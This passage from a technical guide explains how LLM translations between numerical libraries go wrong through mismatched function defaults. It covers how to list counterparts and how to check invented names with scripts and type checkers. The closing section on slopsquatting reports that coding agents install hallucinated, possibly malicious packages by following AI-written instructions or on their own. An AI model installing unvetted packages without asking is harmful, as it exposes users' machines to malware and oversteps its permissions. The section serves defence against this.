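A wrong parameter may not cause an error until later in the program. Phan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Bug Context for PyTorch-to-JAX Translation with LLMs*, collected 163 bugs and their fixes from GPT-4o-mini's translations of 20 PyTorch programs. One program contains a neural-network layer that turns 784 pixel values into 10 outputs. PyTorch stores the layer's weights in a grid of 10 rows and 784 columns, and swaps rows and columns before multiplying. The JAX version multiplied without swapping, so it needed a grid of 784 rows and 10 columns,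 but GPT-4o-mini wrote a call for a random grid of 10 rows and 784 columns.

That request is valid, so JAX carries it out. The program fails several lines later, at the multiplication, because the shapes do not match. If the layer had as many outputs as inputs, the shapes would match either way and the program would run, but it would give wrong answers if someone loaded trained weights from the PyTorch version.

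An argument in the same position can also mean something different in the other library. `np.split(x, 3)` cuts an array into three pieces, while `torch.split(x, 3)` cuts a tensor into pieces of length three. Six numbers become three pairs in NumPy but two triples in PyTorch. Nine numbers become three triples in both, so a test with nine numbers would miss the error.

The obvious PyTorch replacement for `np.convolve` is `torch.nn.functional.conv1d`, which is close but not equivalent. Both slide a short list of weights along the data and add up the products at each position, except that `np.convolve` reverses the weights first. With the data 1, 2, 3 and the weights 1, 2, NumPy gives 4 and 7 at the positions where the weights fully overlap the data, while PyTorch gives 5 and 8. The two agree when the weights are symmetric, such as 1, 2, 1. Many smoothing filters are symmetric, so this mistake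 can go unnoticed for a long time.

Functions that search text can cause a similar error. *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Translation with Verified Multi-Semantic Representations* (2026) gives the example of code that checks whether an ID has exactly the right format. The translation lost the requirement that the whole text fit the pattern, and it failed its tests. Java's `matches` has this requirement, while Python's `re.match` only requires the beginning of the text to fit. A three-digit pattern therefore matches `1234` in Python but not in Java. In the paper's example, the model translated the code correctly once the prompt included a summary of the code, the full-match requirement and a few test cases.

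### Functions that share a name but not a result

The hardest errors to notice come from functions that have the same name in both libraries but do slightly different things. Three examples are common enough in NumPy code to be worth memorizing. In the code below, `x` holds the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and `v` holds 1 and 2, as arrays in NumPy and as tensors in PyTorch.

```python
# NumPy
np.std(x)                     # 1.118
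np.median(x)                  # 2.5
v.repeat(2)                   # 1, 1, 2, 2

# PyTorch, same names
torch.std(x)                  # 1.291
torch.median(x)               # 2.0
v.repeat(2)                   # 1, 2, 1, 2

# PyTorch, same results as NumPy
torch.std(x, correction=0)    # 1.118
torch.quantile(x, 0.5)        # 2.5
v.repeat_interleave(2)        # 1, 1, 2, 2
```

The standard deviation measures how widely numbers spread around their average. Here the average is 2.5, and the squared distances from it add up to 5. By default, NumPy divides this sum by the number of values and takes the square root, which gives √(5/4) = 1.118. PyTorch's *torch.std* divides by one less than the number of values by default, which gives √(5/3) = 1.291. Statisticians use that version to estimate the spread of a larger population from a sample.

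The gap between NumPy's and PyTorch's default standard deviations shrinks as the data grow. It is about 15% for four numbers but only 0.05% for a thousand, so a test with a large array and a loose tolerance can miss it. The difference is obvious for a single number, where NumPy returns 0 and PyTorch returns `nan` ("not a number").

An array with an even number of values has two middle values when sorted, such as 2 and 3 in [1, 2, 3, 4]. `numpy.median` returns their average, while `torch.median` returns the lower one. The two functions agree when the count is odd, so a test for this error needs an array of even length whose two middle values differ.

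NumPy's `repeat` method repeats each element in turn, while PyTorch's repeats the whole sequence, as NumPy's `tile` does. If `v` contains 1 and 2, `v.repeat(2)` gives 1, 1, 2, 2 in NumPy and 1, 2, 1, 2 in PyTorch. Both results have the same length and total, so checking those will not reveal the mistake. Whether the mistake causes an error depends on how the programmer wrote the original call. `np.repeat(v, 2)` would probably become `torch.repeat(v, 2)`, which does not exist, so Python would raise an error. But `v.repeat(2)` is valid in both libraries, so the model can leave it unchanged and produce a wrong result.

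Other pairs of libraries differ in similar ways. For example, PyTorch and JAX have different default number precision, according to *Agentic Framework for Deep Learning workload migration via In-Context Learning* (2026). Even basic arithmetic can change between languages. *Beyond Translation Accuracy* (2026) gives the example of the `%` operator, which returns the remainder of a division. In Python, the remainder takes the sign of the divisor, while in Java and C it takes the sign of the number being divided, so `-7 % 3` is 2 in Python and −1 in Java and C.

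Current models still make this kind of error. *ForTress* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied translations to Python from Fortran, an old language still common in scientific computing. Fortran's `ANINT` rounds a number halfway between two integers away from zero, so 2.5 becomes 3. Models often translate it as `np.round`, which rounds such a number to the nearest even integer, so 2.5 becomes 2. The two functions agree on 2.25 and even on 1.5, so the difference is easy to miss in testing. In Quantum ESPRESSO, a program for simulating materials, this substitution changed all three components of one result from −4 to 4.

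Dai and colleagues gave two models 50 pieces of code that used `ANINT` or a closely related function, and repeated each translation six times. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 mistranslated 46.5 of the pieces and the much newer Claude Opus 5.5 mistranslated 34.5. All 50 pieces contained a known trap, so these results are a poor guide to error rates in ordinary code. Opus 5.5 also produced a new wrong version, `math.floor(x + 0.5)`, which rounds 2.5 correctly but fails for numbers just below 0.5 and turns −2.5 into −2, where Fortran gives −3.

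After a correction in the prompt, the model may still mistranslate the next `ANINT`. Dai and colleagues therefore wrote the correct conversion once, as a rule that an ordinary program applies wherever the function occurs.

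## List the library calls and settle a counterpart for each

A model that translates a whole program at once chooses a replacement for each library call while writing the rest of the code. The person using the model can make these choices beforehand by listing every library call in the original, finding its replacement, and giving the model the results. Programs tend to reuse the same functions, so the list is usually much shorter than the code.

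### Fix the versions, then list the calls

A list of counterparts is reliable only for particular versions of the two libraries. PyTorch (2026) released version 2.15 on October 28, eight weeks and 3,117 commits (recorded code changes) after 2.14. The release replaced the default software that passes data between Nvidia GPUs when a program trains on several of them. Programs that relied on the old default keep the same calls but now run different code, unless someone switches the old software back on.

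The translator should choose the target library version that the finished program will run on and list it in the project's requirements, for example as `torch==2.15.0`. It is best to keep the original program on the NumPy version it already uses, even an old one. If someone upgrades NumPy during the translation, any difference in the results could come from the upgrade or the translation.

Python can produce the list of calls itself. Its `ast` module reads a program's structure without running it:

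```python
import ast
from collections import Counter

tree = ast.parse(open("original.py").read())
names = Counter(ast.unparse(node) for node in ast.walk(tree)
                if isinstance(node, ast.Attribute))
for name, count in names.most_common():
    print(count, name)
```

This prints every dotted name the program uses and how often it appears. The output includes constants such as `np.pi` and functions that the program passes to other functions instead of calling directly, as in `map(np.sqrt, rows)`. It also includes names unrelated to NumPy, which the translator can delete from the list. Methods such as `x.copy` need checking, because the name does not show whether `x` is an array, a list or something else.

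The script misses names without a dot, such as `interp` after `from numpy import interp`. It also misses operators and slices, such as `x[::-1]`, which reverses an array in NumPy. The PyTorch function for this is `torch.flip`. The script does not find NumPy calls inside other packages the program imports, so those packages belong on the list too.

Next to each name, the translator should note which arguments the program passes. A function with six parameters may be hard to replace in full, but most programs use only two or three of them.

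### Sort the calls into three groups

Some NumPy functions have an exact counterpart in PyTorch. Others have one that differs in its name, its defaults or what it returns, and some have none. Here are eight common calls:

| NumPy call | PyTorch call | Counterpart | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| `np.clip(x, 0, 1)` | `torch.clip(x, 0, 1)` | Exact | Nothing |
| `np.moveaxis(x, 0, 1)` | `torch.moveaxis(x, 0, 1)` | Exact | Nothing |
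| `np.max(x, axis=0)` | `torch.amax(x, dim=0)` | Different | `torch.max(x, dim=0)` returns the positions as well as the values |
| `np.transpose(x, (2, 0, 1))` | `torch.permute(x, (2, 0, 1))` | Different | `torch.transpose` only swaps two dimensions |
| `np.percentile(x, 90)` | `torch.quantile(x, 0.9)` | Different | PyTorch takes a fraction, and does not accept whole-number tensors |
| `np.split(x, 3)` | `torch.tensor_split(x, 3)` | Different | PyTorch also accepts lengths that do not divide evenly |
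| `np.polyfit(x, y, 2)` | – | None | Fits a curve to data points |
| `np.interp(t, x, y)` | – | None | Interpolates between data points |

PyTorch's function list is a good place to start. It labels `clip` and `moveaxis` as aliases, and it doesn't include `percentile`, `polyfit` or `interp`. The list doesn't show default values, so the translator also has to open each function's page. A function missing from the main list may be in a specialised module, such as `torch.linalg` for matrix calculations or `torch.fft` for Fourier transforms.

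Splitting seven numbers into three pieces raises an error with `np.split`, which requires equal pieces, while `tensor_split` returns pieces of three, two and two. The two calls agree on every input that `np.split` accepts, but the translation also accepts inputs that used to stop the program. If the original relied on that error to catch bad data, the translation needs its own check.

Which group a function belongs to depends on the target. In a move to JAX, `np.interp` would not be in the last group. JAX has its own version, which adds an option to continue the line beyond the last data point.

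### A full example: replacing np.interp

NumPy's `np.interp` takes the positions where you want a height (`x`), the positions of the data points (`xp`) and their heights (`fp`). If the data points are at positions 1, 2 and 3 and have heights 3, 2 and 0, the result at position 2.5 is 1, halfway between the last two heights. Before the first data point, the function returns the first height, and after the last one it returns the last height. The optional parameters `left` and `right` set other values for positions beyond the ends, and `period` replaces this behavior for positions that wrap around, such as angles.

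PyTorch's `torch.nn.functional.interpolate` is no substitute, because it does not take the positions of the data points. Here it gets the same three heights:

```python
fp = torch.tensor([3.0, 2.0, 0.0])
torch.nn.functional.interpolate(fp.view(1, 1, 3), size=5, mode="linear")
# 3.0, 2.6, 2.0, 0.8, 0.0
```

At five evenly spaced positions from 1 to 3, `np.interp` gives 3, 2.5, 2, 1 and 0. PyTorch's `interpolate` gives slightly different values because, by default, it treats each number as the middle of a pixel. Setting `align_corners=True` makes the two agree, but only because these data points are evenly spaced. If the third point moves from position 3 to position 4, the three points lie on a straight line, and the correct values at five evenly spaced positions from 1 to 4 are 3, 2.25, 1.5, 0.75 and 0. With `align_corners=True`, `interpolate` still returns 3, 2.5, 2, 1 and 0.

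A reply in *Linear interpolation in pytorch* suggested `grid_sample` as a closer match. It can return values at chosen positions, but it also assumes evenly spaced data.

A correct replacement has to find the two data points on either side of each position and then follow the line between them. If the neighbours are at positions x₀ and x₁ with heights y₀ and y₁, the height at x is

y = y₀ + w (y₁ − y₀), where w = (x − x₀) / (x₁ − x₀)

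The weight w is the fraction of the way from the left neighbour to the right one. In PyTorch, `torch.searchsorted` finds the neighbours, and `torch.lerp` calculates y from y₀, y₁ and w.

```python
def interp(x, xp, fp):
    i = torch.searchsorted(xp, x, side="right")
    i = i.clamp(1, len(xp) - 1)
    w = (x - xp[i - 1]) / (xp[i] - xp[i - 1])
    return torch.lerp(fp[i - 1], fp[i], w.clamp(0, 1))
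```

According to PyTorch's *torch.searchsorted* documentation, `side="right"` returns the index `i` for which `xp[i-1] <= x < xp[i]`. The left neighbour is therefore at `i - 1` and the right neighbour at `i`. In the first example, position 2.5 gives `i` = 2, because the third data point is the first one beyond 2.5 and Python counts from 0. The weight is 0.5, so the result is 2 + 0.5 × (0 − 2) = 1, as in NumPy.

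The two `clamp` calls, which limit a number to a range, handle positions at or beyond the ends of the data. For a position before the first data point, `searchsorted` returns 0, so the left neighbour would be at index −1. Python treats −1 as the last element, so the function would silently use the wrong data point. For a position at or after the last data point, `searchsorted` returns 3, which is past the end of the data and causes an error. The first `clamp` prevents both problems by choosing the nearest pair of neighbours. The second keeps w between 0 and 1, so the result stays at the end value instead of continuing the line beyond the data.

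NumPy's documentation gives a second example with the same data points, at positions 0, 1, 1.5, 2.72 and 3.14. The replacement returns the documented values of 3, 3, 2.5, 0.56 and 0. It also returns the correct 0.025 at position 0.1 in the earlier example with squares, where the replacement from the forum failed. This replacement still needs proper testing against the original.

The replacement also works on a GPU and passes gradients on. The gradient with respect to `x` is the slope of the line between the two neighbours, which is −2 at position 2.5. It is zero beyond the ends, where the height is constant. A network that learns the positions therefore gets no gradient to move a position back once it has left the range of the data.

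The data points must be in increasing order, and neither library checks this. The documentation describes the results for data that is out of order as meaningless in NumPy and undefined in PyTorch. The test in NumPy's documentation, `np.all(np.diff(xp) > 0)`, also works in PyTorch with `torch` in place of `np`. The PyTorch inputs must also be floating-point tensors of the same type.

The replacement leaves out `left`, `right` and `period`, so the notes on arguments matter here. If the program uses `left` or `right`, one `torch.where` is enough to add each. Supporting `period` takes more work, because the function has to wrap and sort the positions first, and that code is only needed if a call uses it.

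### Options when nothing matches

Composing the function from smaller ones, as above, is usually the best option because it keeps GPU support and gradients. The same approach works for `np.polyfit`. For a curve of the form ax² + bx + c, `torch.vander(x, 3)` builds a matrix with columns x², x and 1, and `torch.linalg.lstsq` finds the coefficients that best fit the data.

Looking for existing code before writing a replacement can save work. *PyTorch equivalent of np.interpolate* points to an open request for an `interp` function, where users have posted their own versions. The Python project poplar includes a copy of one. hookeai, which includes simulations of materials, has a version with `left` and `right` arguments. A copied version needs the same testing as one a model writes, since the faulty replacement described earlier also came from a forum.

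Keeping the NumPy call is the quickest option:

```python
y = torch.as_tensor(np.interp(x.detach().cpu().numpy(), xp, fp),
                    dtype=x.dtype, device=x.device)
```

Here `xp` and `fp` are still NumPy arrays. Like the forum's workaround, this line loses gradients because it calls `detach()`. The call to `cpu()` also copies the data from the GPU to main memory, and the program has to wait for the copy to finish. Neither problem matters if the line runs once, before training starts, on data that the network does not learn. In a training loop, the repeated copying can cancel out the GPU's speed advantage, and the network stops learning anything that it should learn through the interpolation.

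A third option is a third-party package. `torchinterp1d`, by the Inria researcher Antoine Liutkus, interpolates many sets of data at once. In the package's own test, as reproduced on ecosyste.ms, solving 100,000 interpolation problems with 100 data points each took 8.06 seconds on a CPU and 0.07 seconds on a GPU, about 114 times faster. Such a package is attractive for a function that is hard to write well. It is probably not worth adding to replace five lines like the ones above, because it must be kept compatible with new PyTorch versions. A package may also treat positions beyond the ends of the data differently from NumPy, so its documentation needs to be checked as carefully as PyTorch's.

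### Giving the model the answers

The completed list can go into the prompt. *APIRAT* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar approach on translations between Java and Python. Its system first prompts a model for an ordinary translation and runs tests on it. If the translation fails, the system prompts the model again with three kinds of information about the calls.

The first is an example of real code. Wang and colleagues collected 200,000 sequences of function calls per language from popular projects on GitHub, and the system picks the sequence in the target language that best matches the calls in the original. The second is that sequence translated back into the source language by a model, so the prompt shows which calls correspond. The third is a table of counterparts much like the one above. A model drafted it from the official documentation, and people checked every entry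 and ran test code where the answer was unclear. Each entry gives the source function, its counterparts, a description, and any differences or limits. The table has 586 entries for Java to Python and 179 for Python to Java.

The results below for GPT-3.5 Turbo on two collections of programming problems, CodeNet and AVATAR, show the share of programs that passed their tests.

| Information in the prompt | CodeNet, Python to Java | CodeNet, Java to Python | AVATAR, Python to Java | AVATAR, Java to Python |
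|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 63.5% | 49.6% | 67.5% |
| Model's own translation of the calls | 86.5% | 69.5% | 53.6% | 72.7% |
| Table of counterparts | 86.0% | 68.5% | 54.0% | 72.3% |
| Retrieved call sequences | 85.5% | 71.5% | 54.8% | 73.9% |
| All three kinds | 91.5% | 74.5% | 58.0% | 75.9% |

The table of counterparts alone raised the score by four to five percentage points. However, the model did about as well when it first translated the list of calls without outside information. Much of the benefit may therefore come from finding counterparts for the calls before writing the code. Adding the table to the other two kinds of information raised the score by only zero to 2.4 points.

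Part of the gain could also come from luck on the second attempt, since Wang and colleagues did not report what happens when a model retries without extra information. Stronger models may gain less. With all three kinds of information, GPT-3.5 Turbo improved by 8.4 to 11 points and GPT-4o mini by 3.5 to 6.5, and both models are now old.

These collections are mostly exercises that use the languages' standard functions, which models know well. A reviewed table should help more with rarely used functions, which models often get wrong, as CloudAPIBench showed. It should help most with a company's own library, where a model's list of counterparts would be guesswork.

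Looking up more entries did not always help. For CodeNet programs translated from Python to Java, the score was 85.5% with one entry per call, 86.0% with three or five, and 85.5% with ten. A translator who works from a list of calls can include the entries for the functions in the file being translated.

The system needed a good search to find its information, because a function and its counterpart often have different names. In a separate test, a search that compares meanings found the matching call sequence in the other language about 98% of the time, compared with about 35% for a keyword search. A table for a single project avoids this problem because each source function has its own row.

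### Learning from corrected mistakes

Phan and colleagues gave the model examples of corrected mistakes instead of a table. Each of the 163 bugs from their PyTorch-to-JAX translations has an entry with the faulty code, the error message, an explanation of the fix and the corrected code. They then had GPT-4o-mini retranslate each of the 20 programs with the entries from the other 19 in the prompt.

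The number of corrections needed to make all 20 programs work fell from 163 to 87. This is the most useful result in the study, because the developers counted a program as finished only when it ran and gave the same output as the original. The other scores came mostly from GPT-4o acting as a judge, and they correlated only weakly with the number of corrections. One weakness of counting corrections is that it gives a misspelled name the same weight as a redesigned calculation.

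The stronger GPT-4o needed only 61 corrections without any examples, so anyone who can choose between models should try a stronger one before collecting mistakes. But GPT-4o still made mistakes, and in a large project some are likely to recur across files. Adding each corrected mistake to the table of counterparts takes little effort, and the next prompt can then include it.

### When a fixed rule is better

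A model can fail to follow the table, so Dai and colleagues turned to a fixed rule for Fortran's `ANINT`. Rules of this kind are older than language models. Wang and colleagues cite c2rust, which converts C to Rust, and say that such converters take experts a long time to write and often produce hard-to-read code.

A translation tool can also combine rules with a model. ADELT, published by Linyuan Gong and colleagues in 2023, converts code between neural-network libraries. It used a language model for the structure of the program and a separate dictionary for the function names. A smaller model learned the dictionary from existing code.

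A fixed rule is better when a call occurs often and its replacement is always the same. Suppose a program calls `np.std` 200 times and a model translates each call correctly 98% of the time. On average, four calls will be wrong, with nothing to mark them. A rule that replaces `np.std(x)` with `torch.std(x, correction=0)` will be right or wrong for all 200 calls, and a single good test will show which.

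Rules work badly when the right replacement depends on something the line doesn't show. For example, `x.copy()` should become `x.clone()` if `x` is a tensor but stay as it is if `x` is a list, and Python code often doesn't state the type. A model can usually infer it from the surrounding code. Models are also better than rules at restructuring a calculation that has no direct counterpart.

For NumPy functions, a small file of replacements combines the two approaches:

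```python
# counterparts.py
def std(x, ddof=0):
    return torch.std(x, correction=ddof)

def percentile(x, q):
    return torch.quantile(x, q / 100)
```

The `interp` function from above belongs in the same file. The translator tells the model to call these functions wherever the original calls their NumPy versions, so the model no longer has to account for how PyTorch's defaults differ. If one of the functions is wrong, a single fix corrects every call. But the finished program looks less like ordinary PyTorch, and a newcomer has to read one more file to understand it.

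## Check that every name exists before running the code

A model may ignore the list of counterparts or invent a function that the list does not cover. The first step is therefore to check that every name in the translation exists, which takes seconds and needs no test data.

### Look up the name and its parameters

The quickest way is to ask Python whether the installed library has the name:

```python
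import torch
hasattr(torch, "linspace")   # True
hasattr(torch, "interp")     # False
```

The lookup result applies to the installed version of the library, which may differ from the version described in the online documentation. The lookup should therefore run on the same installation that the finished program will use.

Python's `inspect` module can list a function's parameters without calling it:

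```python
import inspect
import torch.nn.functional as F
list(inspect.signature(F.interpolate).parameters)
# ['input', 'size', 'scale_factor', 'mode', 'align_corners',
#  'recompute_scale_factor', 'antialias']
```

The list confirms that `interpolate` does not take the positions of the data points, as `np.interp` does.

Many of PyTorch's core functions, including `torch.std`, are compiled, so `inspect` cannot read their parameters and raises a `ValueError`. For these functions, a call such as `help(torch.std)` prints the documentation, which starts with the parameters and their defaults.

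### Check a whole file

The script below lists every name starting with `torch.` in a file and reports those missing from the installed PyTorch. Like the earlier script that listed NumPy calls, it reads the file without running it.

```python
import ast, re, torch
from operator import attrgetter

tree = ast.parse(open("translated.py").read())
names = {ast.unparse(node) for node in ast.walk(tree)
         if isinstance(node, ast.Attribute)}
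for name in sorted(names):
    if re.fullmatch(r"torch(\.\w+)+", name):
        try:
            attrgetter(name[6:])(torch)
        except AttributeError:
            print("missing:", name)
```

Suppose `translated.py` contains this function, in which every line of the body is wrong:

```python
import torch
import torch.nn.functional as F

def broken(x, w):
    a = torch.interp(0.3, x, x ** 2)      # no such function
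    b = F.convolve(x, w)                  # no such function
    c = x.copy()                          # no such method
    d = torch.linspace(0.0, 1.0, num=5)   # no such parameter
    return torch.std(x)                   # different default
```

The script prints only `missing: torch.interp`. It misses `F.convolve` because that name starts with an alias, `x.copy` because it doesn't identify `x` as a tensor, and `num` because it doesn't check parameters. It also can't catch `torch.std`, because that function exists. Aliases are easy to add, since the import lines at the top of the file define them. The script can also wrongly report part of PyTorch as missing if a plain `import torch` doesn't load it, as with `torch.utils.tensorboard`.

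*Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis* (Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a similar tool on 200 short Python programs that GPT-5 had written for five libraries, including NumPy. The tool imports each library, lists its functions and compares them with the calls in the program. It found 141 of the 161 faulty programs and raised no false alarms on the other 39. Checking and correcting all 200 took less than 0.2 seconds. Most of the faults were misspelled names, such as `pd.read_exel`, or missing import lines, so the test shows little about how well the tool catches invented names that look more plausible.

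The tool also replaced each unknown name with the real name closest in spelling, which is risky. In one case it changed `np.arrya` to `np.array` when the task called for `np.mean`. Similarly, `torch.interp` is closer in spelling to `torch.inner`, which multiplies vectors, than to `torch.lerp`. When a name doesn't exist, the translator should go back to the list of counterparts.

The most serious gap in a plain name list is that it doesn't show which objects have which methods. *Hallucination Inspector* examined how two open models translated 51 changes from old to new Android functions. Of the 80 invented names, 53 were methods called on an object. In one translation, the model called `setStreamType` on an object that has no such method. Another Android class does have it, so a search of all Android names would find `setStreamType` and miss the error.

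The paper's tool avoids this by following each chain of calls from left to right. It works out the first object's type, looks up the method in the official description of that type, notes what the method returns, and moves on to the next call. It raised no false alarms and found 73% of the faulty translations from one model and 90% from the other. The model judge mentioned earlier, gpt-5-mini, found 67% and 56% respectively, and between a third and a half of its alarms were false. Most of the faults the tool missed were calls to methods that existed but took different arguments.

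### Run a type checker

A type checker does the same job for a whole Python program. It works out what kind of value each variable holds and checks every call, including its parameters, against the library's type information. Mypy and Pyright are widely used type checkers, and PyTorch comes with the type information they need.

```
pyright translated.py
mypy --check-untyped-defs translated.py
```

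In the example above, Pyright reports `torch.interp`, `F.convolve` and `num`. It does not report `x.copy()`, because nothing in the file specifies the type of `x`. If the first line of the function becomes `def broken(x: torch.Tensor, w: torch.Tensor):`, Pyright reports that call too. These annotations do not change how the program runs, so it is worth asking the model to include them in every function it translates.

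The option in the Mypy command matters, because by default Mypy skips functions without annotations. It would find nothing wrong with this file.

Type checkers also raise false alarms. For example, many PyTorch functions accept NumPy's `axis` in place of `dim`, but their type information may list only `dim`, so a checker can reject a call that works.

### How much type checkers catch

Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested Mypy and Pyright on code that six models had written from requests. The models were Claude 3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small open models (Gemma2 2B, Granite 3B and Qwen3 8B). Newer models have replaced all six. The requests came from three benchmarks: DS-1000 (1,000 data science problems over seven libraries), ODEX (945 problems in four human languages over 79 libraries) and BigCodeBench (1,140 problems over 139 libraries).

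The range given earlier, 8.1% to 40% of responses, comes from the paper's summary. In the detailed results, 8.1% is the share of GPT-4's *errors* on DS-1000 that involved nonexistent features, so the true range for responses probably starts lower. For the three small models, the paper gives the share of all responses, which ranges from 5.4% to 22.2%.

The study compared the two type checkers with a grammar and with o3-mini, an older OpenAI model that judged whether the code would run. The grammar is a set of formal rules that accepts a library call only if it matches the functions and parameters in the library's built-in documentation. The table shows the lowest and highest share of nonexistent features that each method caught across the six models.

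| Method | DS-1000 | ODEX | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyright | 39–85% | 26–71% | 14–44% |
| Mypy | 26–53% | 12–70% | 3–10% |
| Grammar | 13–20% | 8–18% | 6–19% |
| o3-mini | 26–78% | 2–34% | 14–50% |

Pyright is the best choice of the four. It caught at least as much as o3-mini on all three benchmarks for each of the three larger models, and usually far more. o3-mini beat Pyright mainly on code from the small models. The grammar did badly partly because it only recognises calls that begin with the library's name or usual alias. For example, it missed an invented parameter of scikit-learn's `CountVectorizer` because the program had imported `CountVectorizer` by name. Mypy took about one second per program, Pyright 2.5 seconds and o3-mini four.

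A line that Pyright flags is worth checking, but it may be correct. On BigCodeBench, only 34% of the GPT-4 programs that Pyright flagged contained an error of any kind.

The detection rates are also too high, because a tool can flag a faulty program for an unrelated reason. In their manual review of 600 failures, described earlier, Miranda-Pena and colleagues checked whether Mypy or Pyright had reported the actual problem and judged whether any static analysis tool could have found it.

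| Share of the sampled failures | DS-1000 | ODEX | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by Mypy or Pyright | 56.7% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
| Flagged for the right reason | 37.6% | 4.0% | 10.0% |
| Possible to find without running the code | 77.0% | 70.5% | 48.5% |

The last row is an estimated upper limit for this kind of check. It depends on the reviewers' judgement, although two people labelled a third of the cases and mostly agreed.

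The tools fall short largely because a Python variable can hold different types of data as the program runs. For example, pandas can return an average as a Series (a single column) or a DataFrame (a table), depending on how many columns the program averages. Of the two, only a Series has a `unique` method, so a checker that can't infer the type of `result` can't determine whether `result.unique()` is valid.

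A better checker could follow many of these changes, which explains much of the gap between the second and third rows. But some types depend on the data. No tool can detect from the code alone that a column contains both numbers and text, or that a filter removes every row. These cases are above the ceiling, as are failures caused by vague requests or faulty tests.

Vague requests should matter less in translation, because the original program defines the inputs and outputs. On DS-1000, which has the longest requests, vague requests caused only about 1% of the sampled failures, so its 77% ceiling is probably the best guide for translated code.

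Type checkers also miss some errors in PyTorch code because they don't distinguish tensors by shape or by the type of number they hold. For example, `torch.quantile(torch.tensor([1, 2, 3, 4]), 0.5)` passes the type check but fails when run, because the function does not accept integer tensors.

### In compiled languages, compile the file

In Rust, Go, Java or C++, the compiler checks names more strictly than any Python tool, because it has to know the type of every variable. `cargo check` for Rust and `g++ -fsyntax-only` for C++ run these checks without producing a finished program. Compiling would have exposed the misplaced `setStreamType` in the Android example.

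Most files do not compile alone, which makes this check difficult. For *Delulu*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) collected code from public projects in seven languages and had a model change one name in each piece to an invented one. They kept a pair only if the original ran without errors and the altered version failed with the expected error. Only about 5% of the source files could stand alone, since most needed other files from the same project. Among pairs from the standalone files, only about 40% passed at the first attempt. After a model fixed the setup, for example by installing missing system libraries, about 75% passed.

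When a single translated file fails to compile, the translator should read the error before concluding that the model made a mistake. If the error is an unknown method on a known type, the model probably invented the method or kept it from the source language. A missing header or module may only mean that the rest of the project is absent. Building the files together will show whether that is the cause.

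Erfanian and colleagues also used their 1,951 pairs to test eight models as judges. A judge scored a point only if it accepted the original and rejected the altered version, so random guessing would score 25%. Scores ranged from 52.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 92.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. The pairs were deliberately hard, as each had already misled earlier judges, and stronger models have come out since. But even the best judge was right on only 83.4% of the pairs where the invented name was in an import line. Looking up the name in the installed library is faster and gives the same answer every time.

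### Fixing what the checks find

Sending the error report back to a model can make a program run without making it correct. Miranda-Pena and colleagues had o3-mini repair the programs that had failed. With Pyright's report, the share of GPT-4's DS-1000 programs that ran rose from 76.8% to 82.1%, but the share that gave correct results rose only from 47.7% to 48.7%, so most of the newly running programs gave wrong results. In a translation, a repair like this replaces an obvious error with one that is easy to miss because the program still runs.

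Repair also often failed to remove nonexistent features. After repair, the share of faulty GPT-4 programs that used them fell from 8.1% to 2.4% on DS-1000, but it barely changed on BigCodeBench (36.6% to 34.5%) and rose on ODEX (13.7% to 16.0%). Repair left fewer faulty programs overall, so an unchanged share can still mean fewer nonexistent features. Giving the model the right counterpart along with the error is better, because it then does not have to guess again.

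Another approach prevents the model from writing undocumented names. The model produces text in small pieces, and at each step a grammar can block any piece that would lead to an unknown function or parameter. This requires control over how the model generates text, so the researchers tried it only on the three small open models.

The share of responses with nonexistent features fell in six of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, sometimes only slightly, and rose in the other three. The share of correct programs also fell in six of the nine. The average response took 35 seconds instead of 22.

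One example shows why correct programs did not become more common. The task was to draw a horizontal stem plot, a chart of lines with markers at their ends. Without the restriction, the model used a parameter that the plotting function did not have. With the restriction, it used only real parameters, but none of them made the plot horizontal.

### Do not install a package just because an import failed

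When an import line fails, Python prints the missing name, and many people then run `pip install` with that name. This can be dangerous because anyone can register an unused name on PyPI or npm. An attacker can find out which names models tend to invent and publish harmful code under them. This is usually called slopsquatting, a term that *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) traces to a conversation in April 2025. Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security had already documented the attack in 2023.

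Checking that a package exists does not help if an attacker has published a malicious package under the invented name. Joseph Spracklen, who led the largest count of invented packages, explains in Communications of the ACM that once the malicious package is public, it appears on any master list of real packages.

There are now several documented cases:

- Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher, found an invented npm package, `react-codeshift`, in 237 code repositories. Eriksen, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, traces it to a set of AI-written instruction files for coding agents, published in October 2025, which other people then copied. The name blends two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. Eriksen registered it in January 2026 as a harmless placeholder and still saw one to four downloads a day, which he attributes to agents following the instructions.
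- Churilov found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months. At least one of the packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had earlier found and removed malware.
- In August 2026, attackers published nearly 800 malicious npm packages within 48 hours. Loupia (2026), in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, links the campaign to names that AI models might invent. The packages infected a computer as soon as a program imported them.

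Attackers can also reach people through AI assistants that install software themselves, as researchers showed in an experiment reported in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026).

Only about 1% of the names in Churilov's study were registered, so a random invented name is unlikely to lead to a malicious package. But such a package can do serious harm, and avoiding it is easy. Importing a package runs its code, so it isn't safe to import an unfamiliar one just to look up its functions with the script above.

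Even a correct import can lead someone to install the wrong package when the import name and the registry name differ. For example, a program that imports `cv2` needs the package `opencv-python`. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), such mismatches caused most of an automatic package checker's mistakes. A model can also suggest a real package that does something else. For example, a model may recommend `tabula` for extracting tables from PDF files (Schipper, *Slopsquatting*, 2026), but the PDF tool is `tabula-py`, while `tabula` formats text tables and had its last release in 2012.

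A translator can avoid most of this by deciding which packages the new program may use before the model writes any code. If the requirements file lists only `torch`, importing any other outside package is an error in the translation, and the model should rewrite that part with PyTorch functions. If the program needs another package, the install command should come from the library's official documentation, and the registry page should show known maintainers, a link to the source code and a history of releases. A coding agent needs the same restriction, because it may otherwise install packages without asking.

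## Test each function against the original

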